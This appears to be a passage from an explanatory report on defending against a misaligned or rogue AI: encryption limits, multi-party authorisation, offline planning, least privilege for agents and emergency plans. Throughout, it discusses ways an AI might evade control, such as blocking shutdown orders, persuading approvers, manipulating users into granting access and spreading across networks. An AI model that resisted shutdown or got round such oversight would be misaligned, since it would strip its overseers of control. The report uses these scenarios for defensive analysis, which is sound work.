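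AIvan can still cut the line, and no cipher can guarantee that a message arrives. But Bob can follow a rule he and Alice agreed on in advance, such as shutting down every hall if no valid number has arrived by 3 a.m. A misaligned AI that wants to keep running would then gain nothing by blocking Alice's message.

### Encryption that relies on hard problems

Unlike a one-time pad, everyday encryption uses a short key, often 256 bits, to protect files that may be millions of times longer. Shannon's guarantee doesn't cover this, because normally only one possible key turns the ciphertext into readable text, so an attacker who tried them all would recognise the right one.

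A 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. A billion computers each trying a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10⁴² years to try them all, so such a search is infeasible even for a superintelligence. But this limit applies only to trying keys one by one, and nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use have no mathematical shortcut.

Public-key encryption lets people who have never met agree on a key over a network, so nobody has to carry one, but its security depends on particular mathematical problems being hard. For RSA, one of the oldest of these systems, the problem is to find the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. Mathematicians have not proved that this is hard, and in the 1990s Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could do it quickly.

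P versus NP is the open question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A guess at an encryption key is quick to check, so if the answer were yes, then in principle no encryption with short keys would be safe. However, "quickly" has a technical meaning that allows methods too slow to use, so Knodel (2026) says in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that the consequences would depend on how efficient the methods were. If the answer were no, that wouldn't prove any particular cipher safe, because some problems are hard only in rare cases. AI has not settled the question, as Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* in November. The one-time pad is safe whichever answer is correct.

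### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI did refute a related assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables that can each be true or false. The puzzle lists conditions on three variables each, such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true". The task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra variable doubles the work. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fraction of n. The hypothesis, which the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some constant c above zero.

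OpenAI announced on 26 October, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its model had disproved the hypothesis. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) gives the running time of the model's algorithm. The exponent is proportional to n log log n / √(log n), which eventually falls below any constant fraction of n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation. The o(n) in its title means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Both companies put their proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

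The fraction falls so slowly that log log n / √(log n), with base-2 logarithms, is still about 0.9 for a puzzle with a billion variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it tries every choice unless the puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the puzzle's conditions). The observable universe contains roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms, so nobody will ever write down a puzzle large enough for this algorithm to save any time. Engineers already solve many large logic puzzles with other programs, and Fortnow predicts that the new algorithm will never beat those programs.

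The result also doesn't carry over to every other hard problem. According to Fortnow and Gasarch, it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

Ciphers raise the same difficulty. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key, and the logic puzzle that describes it has 20,000 variables, most of them for the cipher's intermediate steps. Trying every key takes 2¹²⁸ attempts. Solving the puzzle is faster only if the number of steps is 2 raised to a power below 0.64% of the number of variables (128 ÷ 20,000).

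The refutation has nevertheless affected cryptography. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a new panel of cryptographers, mentions recent attacks that use the refutation to break one family of post-quantum systems in slightly less than exponential time. Researchers had also used the hypothesis for years to argue that many other problems were hard. Those problems may still be hard, but that argument no longer works. A defender who relies on an unproved assumption now has more reason to worry that a superintelligence would know it is false.

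### Weaknesses in the encryption people use

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods on which internet security depends. These flaws lie in the underlying mathematics, so they are as old as the methods themselves. The companies had told the US government about them, and on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA and two other US bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

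The privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that officials have not said which systems are affected. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common public-key methods (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

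On 30 November, Anthropic had published separate results about the post-quantum systems themselves. Two of the US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, depend on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. A Claude model found a way for a quantum computer to attack the structured lattices these standards use. If engineers enlarged the lattices in a certain way, security would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. At the sizes in use, however, CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, and older attacks that are already infeasible would need far fewer. Other results in the same release strengthened the case for unstructured lattices.

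CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack but doesn't know whether they can make it practical. The question matters to many people because ML-KEM protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually alongside an older algorithm (Martin, 2026, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*).

These findings make one threat in RAND's scenario look much less hypothetical. AI can now find unknown weaknesses in widely used encryption, and the NSA is recommending the same remedy that Alice and Bob chose. The episode also supports RAND's view that buying time is valuable, because the companies found the weaknesses before there was an immediate threat and a replacement based on different mathematics was already available.

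CIRG recommends combining two ciphers that depend on different kinds of mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and designing systems so that operators can replace a cipher quickly. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, argues that this ability is a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. Combining ciphers is sensible, but an AI exceptionally good at mathematics might break both, which would be a common-cause failure.

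How long a cipher has to last depends on how long the message must stay secret. The NSA warned that adversaries are already storing encrypted data to read once they can decrypt it. This hardly matters for an order to shut down hall 4 tonight, but a plan that has to stay secret for ten years needs encryption today that can withstand the next ten years of mathematical advances by AI.

Anthropic and OpenAI have restricted access to their findings and are keeping their methods secret, which should slow human attackers. This secrecy offers less protection against a misaligned copy of one of the models involved, which could presumably find the same weaknesses again. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. Defenders would have to replace the vulnerable encryption to protect against an AI that evades those safeguards.

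An attacker may not need to break encryption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this point in *NSA*, a blog post about what the agency might be able to decipher. He argued that planting weaknesses in software and standards would make sense for the agency even if it had powerful but expensive mathematical attacks. An AI could also target the people who hold the keys.

### Requiring several people to agree

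Vermeer and Heitzenrater describe people as side channels, meaning routes that bypass a security protocol without breaking it. They argue that persuasion is unreliable, because the AI can't be sure it will work and a failed attempt may reveal what the AI is trying to do. Multi-party authorisation makes persuasion harder still, since the AI has to persuade several people, any of whom might report it.

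Suppose a laboratory requires three officers to approve any extension of its AI's access. The AI tries to persuade all three, each decides independently, and an officer who refuses has a 30% chance of reporting the attempt.

| Chance of persuading each officer | Chance that all three approve | Chance that at least one reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8% | 56% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 39% |
| 90% | 73% | 9% |

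The rule works very well against an AI that persuades one officer in five. But an AI that persuades nine in ten usually gets its approvals and is seldom reported, so the argument for detection is weakest where the AI is most capable. Persuasion experiments so far don't show where a superintelligence would fall in this table.

The officers may not decide independently either. If all three read the same AI-written briefing describing the request as routine, they may all sign it. They would not notice an attempt at persuasion, so they would not report one. The laboratory could reduce this risk by having each officer check the request separately against original records.

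Software that counts approvals also gives no protection if the AI controls it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater suggest shared-secret schemes, which divide a password among several people so that no single person or computer stores it. In a scheme that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the password is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Ann, Ben and Cara each know a different point on the line. Any two can draw the line and read off the password, but one alone can't, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. Real schemes use arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, so that one point makes no password more likely than another. To require all three people, the laboratory can use a curve that takes three points to determine.

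As with the one-time pad, extra computing power doesn't help an attacker who has too few parts. But if the officers put their parts together on a computer the AI can read, the AI will have the password.

Multi-party authorisation makes any action slower and easier to block. This is useful when the action is giving an AI more access, but it could be disastrous in an emergency. A laboratory can therefore require three officers to agree before a restriction is loosened, while allowing any one of them to tighten it. The worst that an AI could then achieve by deceiving a single officer would be an unnecessary shutdown.

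### How much of the world can people harden?

A commentary on the RAND paper, which considers hardening the world against an AI takeover difficult but worth attempting, objects that several of these safeguards have already failed against human attackers. Its main example is Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an air-gapped Iranian uranium plant. It adds that an attacker can get round Faraday cages and cryptography by manipulating the people who use them, and that an AI may need only a very narrow channel to the outside world.

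Most of these failures were in what RAND calls practices, and left the underlying primitives intact. Stuxnet needed a physical route into the plant, and somebody almost certainly carried it in on a device, probably without knowing. The Americans who exposed Fuchs exploited repeated keys and never broke a properly used one-time pad. These cases are a good reply to anyone who thinks a superintelligence would be omnipotent, but an institution needs its practices to hold too. The commentary quotes the RAND paper as suggesting that many existing safeguards against people might also keep out an arbitrarily intelligent AI. That is too optimistic about any safeguard that less capable human attackers have already defeated.

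The commentary also objects that hardening takes years, because engineers have to keep reassessing each defence, and AI might advance too fast for them. NIST published its first standards for post-quantum encryption in 2024, and Anthropic and OpenAI had still expected to need several more years to adopt them. They now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, with their most critical systems done earlier, so an alarm can evidently speed up the work a great deal. But both companies are rich, have expert staff and are replacing one type of safeguard with another that was ready to install, so a town's water company would probably take longer.

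The number of systems to defend is an even greater difficulty. The commentary lists nuclear and chemical weapons, food and water supplies, power stations and self-driving cars among the things an AI might use against people. If defenders secured 99.9% of 10,000 dangerous sites, a capable attacker could look for the ten that remained open. An AI might also invent a weapon that nobody has thought of defending against, and cryptography would not help with that.

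Even so, the commentary doesn't dismiss RAND's approach, because a world better defended against attack would be safer whoever had built the AI. Alignment and containment at the source protect people only if the developer uses them, and a criminal with a copy of a powerful model could remove both. The commentary recommends that governments give fewer people access to dangerous weapons and add safeguards so that an attacker would have to deceive a longer chain of people. Those measures would also help against human terrorists, so they are worth taking even if RAND is wrong about superintelligence.

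The limits that don't depend on unproved assumptions are most useful for rare decisions that a few people can make slowly. Giving an AI more access is one such decision, and ordering its shutdown can be another if Alice and Bob have exchanged their list in advance. These limits are less useful for running a power grid, because its operators have to match supply to demand from second to second and can't look up every adjustment on a sheet of paper.

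## Can institutions plan offline or restrict what AI can reach?

An institution can keep a shutdown plan on paper, out of reach of any network, but it cannot run a power grid that way. To expose less to an AI, it can move sensitive work off digital systems or keep AI away from the systems that hold it. Several organisations have tried working offline against human opponents, and their experience shows the benefits and drawbacks. Restrictions on AI agents are newer, so the evidence on them is mostly expert recommendations.

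### Sealed filings in the US federal courts

American federal courts keep case documents in an electronic system called CM/ECF. The public can read most of them, but judges seal some, for instance to protect an informant. In January 2021, after hackers broke into many government systems, the courts found signs that someone had also reached the sealed filings. U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Addresses Cybersecurity Breach* (2021) announced that courts would accept "highly sensitive" documents only on paper or a device such as a memory stick, and would store them on a stand-alone computer. The judiciary admitted this would be a burden.

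The courts limited the burden by keeping the category small. Most presentence reports could stay in CM/ECF under seal, and in most criminal cases so could documents about defendants cooperating with prosecutors.

In the summer of 2025 the courts discovered a second breach. According to Bloomberg Law's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025), a foreign adversary had targeted sealed documents in espionage and other cases, through weaknesses related to those behind the first breach. Courts also worried that criminal gangs might learn who the informants were. The 2021 rules had let many documents about cooperating defendants stay online, so they had probably never protected some of the most sensitive material.

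At least 14 courts tightened their rules that year. Polantz and Graef report in *Federal courts go old school to paper filings after hack* that the court covering Miami told lawyers to deliver confidential filings in a plain envelope marked "SEALED DOCUMENT". Maryland's court accepted them by hand or by post. The court in Brooklyn kept them digital but set up a separate way to submit them online. The courts that had announced changes handled only a small part of federal business.

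Many of the paper rules didn't last. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Notice Regarding Recent Cyber Attacks and the Court’s Response* (2025) withdrew temporary filing rules that had been in force for 38 days, though the most sensitive documents could still receive special treatment. Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025) describes a compromise that more than 20 courts adopted that September, under which lawyers could file sealed documents electronically but nobody could open them online afterwards.

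The new procedures also made it harder for the public to see documents that judges had unsealed. Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* (2025) found no uniform procedure for putting unsealed paper filings online. Its reporter asked clerks in a dozen districts for documents that would once have been available online. Half uploaded the right file, and the rest never replied.

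Filing on paper kept new documents out of a system that spies were reading. It did not protect the filings already there, and lawyers presumably still wrote the new ones on networked computers. Sealed filings are also easy to take offline, because they have few readers and can usually wait a day for delivery.

The judiciary's long-term remedy is a better digital system. In March 2026 it brought forward the replacement of CM/ECF by two to three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Courts Speed Up Plans for New Case System After Cyber Attacks* (2026). Even with paper filing, the courts still depended on other digital systems. *Federal bankruptcy courts dealing with outages after contractor cyberattack* (Greig, 2026) reports that in October an attack on one contractor, BAE Systems, stopped the production of bankruptcy notices for every federal bankruptcy court in the country.

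### British advice to keep a plan on paper

In October 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies to plan how they would keep working and rebuild if a cyberattack disabled their computers. It advised them to keep the plan on paper or otherwise offline, and to include ways for staff to communicate without work email. The centre had counted 204 nationally significant attacks in a year, up from 89 the year before. One of these attacks had just stopped car production at Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks.

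This advice mainly protects availability. A company that keeps its recovery plan only on its own network can't read the plan when an attack takes the network down. A printed copy also protects integrity, because an intruder can't change it remotely. But printing does little for confidentiality if somebody typed the plan on an office computer first.

A printed plan costs very little, though someone has to replace it whenever a telephone number or supplier changes. Carrying out the plan costs much more. A shop can write receipts by hand for a few days, but a car factory that has to match thousands of parts to each vehicle may have to stop production.

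### Motorcycle messengers and pagers

Millennium Challenge 2002 was an American war game in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the forces of a fictional enemy in the Persian Gulf. His opponents expected to disrupt his communications and listen to whatever he used instead. He sent orders by motorcycle messenger and other old-fashioned methods, then launched a surprise attack that sank 16 American ships in the simulation. The organisers put the ships back and restricted what he could do for the rest of the exercise, and Van Riper gave up his command in protest.

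The messengers denied the American side a source of warning, but a courier takes hours to deliver a message that radio delivers at once. Van Riper coped by telling his officers what he wanted to achieve and leaving many decisions to them, so they needed fewer messages. A laboratory could likewise agree in advance that the night shift will shut down a hall without waiting for an order if it sees certain signs.

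But one war game is weak evidence. Umpires decide how quickly a simulated courier arrives and whether anyone stops him. Van Riper's opponents were also people who had prepared mainly for electronic communications, while an AI with access to traffic cameras might notice motorcycle couriers.

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, tried something similar against Israel. In early 2024 its leader told members to give up their mobile phones, which he believed Israel was using to track them, and the group relied more on pagers. A simple pager only receives messages, so it reveals less about its owner's location. Communication was slower, though, because the recipient had to find another way to reply.

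Israeli intelligence had tampered with the pagers before Hezbollah received them. On 17 September 2024 thousands of them exploded across Lebanon, and hand-held radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000.

Hezbollah reduced its exposure to one kind of surveillance by trusting a supplier it knew too little about. It also bought the same device for thousands of people, so one compromised supply chain reached them all. An institution preparing to work without its usual systems could make the same mistake if it ordered all its emergency radios from one company through purchasing software that an AI helps to run. Paper is harder to compromise this way, and people can buy it almost anywhere.

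### From the meeting room to the outside world

A group that meets offline can keep its deliberations private, but its information still comes from digital systems and its orders usually have to go through them. Suppose six directors leave their phones outside a room and decide to cut the power to a data centre. Even if an AI did not help prepare their briefing, it may notice from their calendars and phone activity that all six stopped using their phones at the same time. The directors then have to carry out the decision in a building with electronic locks, and perhaps warn customers whose services will stop.

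Offline communication also scales badly unless people have organised it beforehand. Suppose a ministry has to warn 200 power stations by courier, and each journey takes an hour. A single courier travelling from station to station would need 200 hours. If every place that has the message sends out one courier each hour, the number of informed places doubles every hour, and all 200 stations have the message within eight hours. But this works only if each station already knows where to send its couriers and how to recognise a genuine one.

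People have to rehearse such a switch because they can't look up the instructions on a system that has failed, and because staff who know the procedure leave. If a fifth of staff leave each year, only about half of those who took part in a drill will still be there three years later (0.8³, or 51%). Drills also reveal small omissions, such as a list of home telephone numbers that exists only on the server. Henderson (2026), in *'Cybersecurity incident' causes circuit court's paper-only switch*, reports that a large state court in Chicago switched to paper after an incident and told people to expect delays that week. A court can survive a week of delays, but even an hour of confusion could be too long for a laboratory trying to stop an AI that is already acting against it.

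### Least privilege for AI agents

Keeping AI away from sensitive systems would let people keep using their computers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the work of more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and has a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents. The first of the companion report's ten principles is least privilege. Under this principle, an agent's access should change with its task, and someone must explicitly authorise any increase.

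Suppose an agent has to arrange Tuesday's power-cut drill in hall 4. The laboratory lets it read Tuesday's staff rota and write to one calendar, and both permissions end when it has finished. If it asks for the electrician's address, a person decides whether to share it. An agent with permanent access to everyone's email could do the job with fewer interruptions, but it would also learn about every other drill.

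Casper and Mindermann divide enforcement among three parties. The agent's developer builds in checks that run before the agent uses a tool. The institution using the agent decides which actions need fresh approval. The cloud company supplies an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. Official guidance in Singapore and China recommends least privilege for agents, but the companion report acknowledges that this guidance is not yet enforceable regulation. The report also quotes a warning from Huawei's cloud business not to grant permissions "with a single click to save time".

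The principle works best for narrow tasks. An assistant asked to "help with my work" may need access to someone's whole inbox, calendar and files, and the principle then excludes almost nothing. Institutions could give agents smaller tasks, but much of the reason to use an agent is that people don't have to divide the work up for it.

Approvals also take time and attention. An official who spends ten seconds on each of 200 daily requests will spend more than half an hour on them, and by the end may be approving them without reading them. Casper and Mindermann list this kind of overload among the problems human oversight must overcome. An institution could ask for approval only when an action is irreversible or opens a new system, which would leave the official few enough requests to consider properly.

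Least privilege limits what an agent can reach, but it can't ensure that the agent reports honestly on what it finds. An AI that only summarises field reports for a minister has very narrow access, yet it can still mislead the minister by leaving things out. The restrictions also depend on software, so they are weaker if the same AI model writes or administers the code that enforces them.

### Apollo Research's proposals

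Researchers can't yet say reliably which abilities or tendencies would make an AI escape control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore recommend working on where an AI operates and what it can do there, which people can already decide. They examine its deployment context (its purpose and surroundings), its affordances (its resources and opportunities for affecting the world) and its permissions (what it is allowed to do with them).

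If an AI summarises sensor readings at a waterworks, its deployment context is high-stakes, so the operators should first ask how a failure there could spread to other systems. They shouldn't connect the AI to the pumps, because the task doesn't require that affordance. The AI does need the sensor data, but only with permission to read it. Stix and colleagues also warn that a future AI might manipulate poorly informed users into giving it more affordances or permissions, so the staff who use the AI shouldn't be able to connect it to the pumps themselves.

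Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to weaken these limits. They argue that as AI improves, institutions will keep giving it more access until society reaches a "state of vulnerability". From then on, AI systems have, or could get, enough access and ability to cause a loss of control. Misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger it, so solving alignment would not remove the danger. They think it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat.

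Their conclusion depends on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a trigger stays at 2% a year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). If safety work instead halves the annual risk every year, starting from 2%, the total never reaches 4%. Stix and colleagues therefore recommend holding the state of vulnerability in permanent suspension, with threat models, rules on acceptable deployments, monitoring and emergency plans that are easy to carry out. This is demanding, because the institutions would have to maintain those measures for as long as they relied on the AI.

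### The pressure to grant access

Institutions can also face strong pressure to give AI more access. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy mandates agents for battle management, which Stix and colleagues would class as a high-stakes context, and requires data holders to justify any refusal to share. A commander who applied least privilege strictly would be slower than one who didn't, and might have to justify the restrictions.

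Writing for RAND, Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, tries to answer this pressure by arguing that countries and companies should compete for the net benefit of AI, after subtracting the harm from accidents and misuse. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly. AI agents act fast and work inside systems that are already complex, so Jackson expects "normal AI accidents" to become a regular source of harm. He cites a Deloitte survey of companies already using AI, in which only one in five said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

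Suppose one company adopts agents at once, gains £100 million a year and loses £40 million of it to accidents. A rival spends two years on restrictions and backup procedures before it starts, then gains the same amount each year but loses only £15 million. The first company is ahead in total earnings for almost seven years, and then the rival overtakes it.

The comparison also shows where Jackson's case for restraint is weak. Seven years is a long time for a manager whose bonus depends on this year's results, or for a government that fears losing a war in the meantime. The early company might also use its lead to drive the careful one out of business. Jackson's argument is stronger where accidents are frequent and spread between organisations, because companies then see the harm early, and those that can keep operating gain an advantage. It is weaker for a single catastrophe that comes without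 warning, and he concentrates on futures between catastrophe and abundance.

### Emergency plans

If restrictions fail, someone has to decide that an emergency has begun. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. AI companies' safety frameworks differed on how to escalate a risk, and governments and companies had no common framework for analysing one. The study recommends clear escalation procedures, regular exercises, and containment measures that people can apply quickly. It warns that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

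A laboratory setting a threshold for shutdowns has to weigh false alarms against missed incidents. If only one alarm in 50 is real and each shutdown costs £2 million, the laboratory spends £100 million for every real incident it stops. That is worth spending to prevent a catastrophe but not a minor incident. People are more likely to judge this well if they decide in advance than if they decide during an alarm, late at night and under pressure from customers.

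RAND has also watched officials and experts attempt a response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers, filling 50 places in all. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through systems around the world.

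The participants badly wanted to know who was behind the attack, because the best responses were incompatible. They favoured preparing for a military confrontation if China was responsible, but needed China's help at once if a rogue AI was. An AI able to alter the evidence could exploit this uncertainty, so measures that make sense regardless of the attacker are especially valuable. The participants' suggestions included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

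In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down selected systems but doubted that the government could do it. Some suggested building physical switches into machines. Participants also wanted backups for essential services such as food, finance and health care. Only one group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the telephone and data network, so the government would need another trusted way to communicate. The other groups' omission is striking because every response participants discussed required companies and foreign governments to cooperate.

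Experienced participants in the exercises, faced with a rogue AI, asked for plans and equipment they believed the United States did not have. The exercises can't show how likely such a crisis is, because RAND wrote the scenario and made the AI capable enough to spread worldwide.

### Could governments disable the internet?

The most extreme plans assume that a rogue AI has already spread around the world and threatens humanity. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND researcher Vermeer examines three responses that the United States might attempt alone and at short notice, and finds serious problems with all of them.

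One option is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take 150 detonations to strongly affect a tenth of the world's land. Even then, buildings might shield many computers, and nobody could find out how many without trying it. The pulses could also wreck the power supplies that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate. For the plan to make sense, the pulses must do enough damage, enough weapons must be available, the AI must suffer more than humanity does, and nobody must retaliate. If these four conditions were independent and each had an even chance of holding, the chance of all four holding would be about 6%.

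Disabling the internet would be difficult because its designers built it to survive the loss of many parts. It has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, more than a thousand exchange points, and many private and satellite links. Much of this belongs to organisations outside the United States. Vermeer thinks governments might be able to disrupt most traffic for a time, but a complete physical shutdown is not feasible. A capable AI might find other routes. Meanwhile, finance, public safety and industry would lose services they depend on. The AI would still be running on the computers it had reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

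Vermeer also considers sending specialised AI programs to compete with the rogue AI or remove it. He thinks this is relatively more likely to work, partly because the defenders could run their programs on whole data centres while the rogue AI had to find computing power wherever it could. But the idea is speculative. Tightly controlled programs may be too limited to win, and giving them enough freedom to win may create another AI that people can't control.

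Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention especially important. He deliberately left local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, out of his analysis, but says they are probably critical parts of a wider strategy. Governments that had planned together could use such measures quickly in many places, with less harm to everyone else. Staff at each site would need their instructions before the crisis began, because the network that normally carries them might be compromised or switched off.
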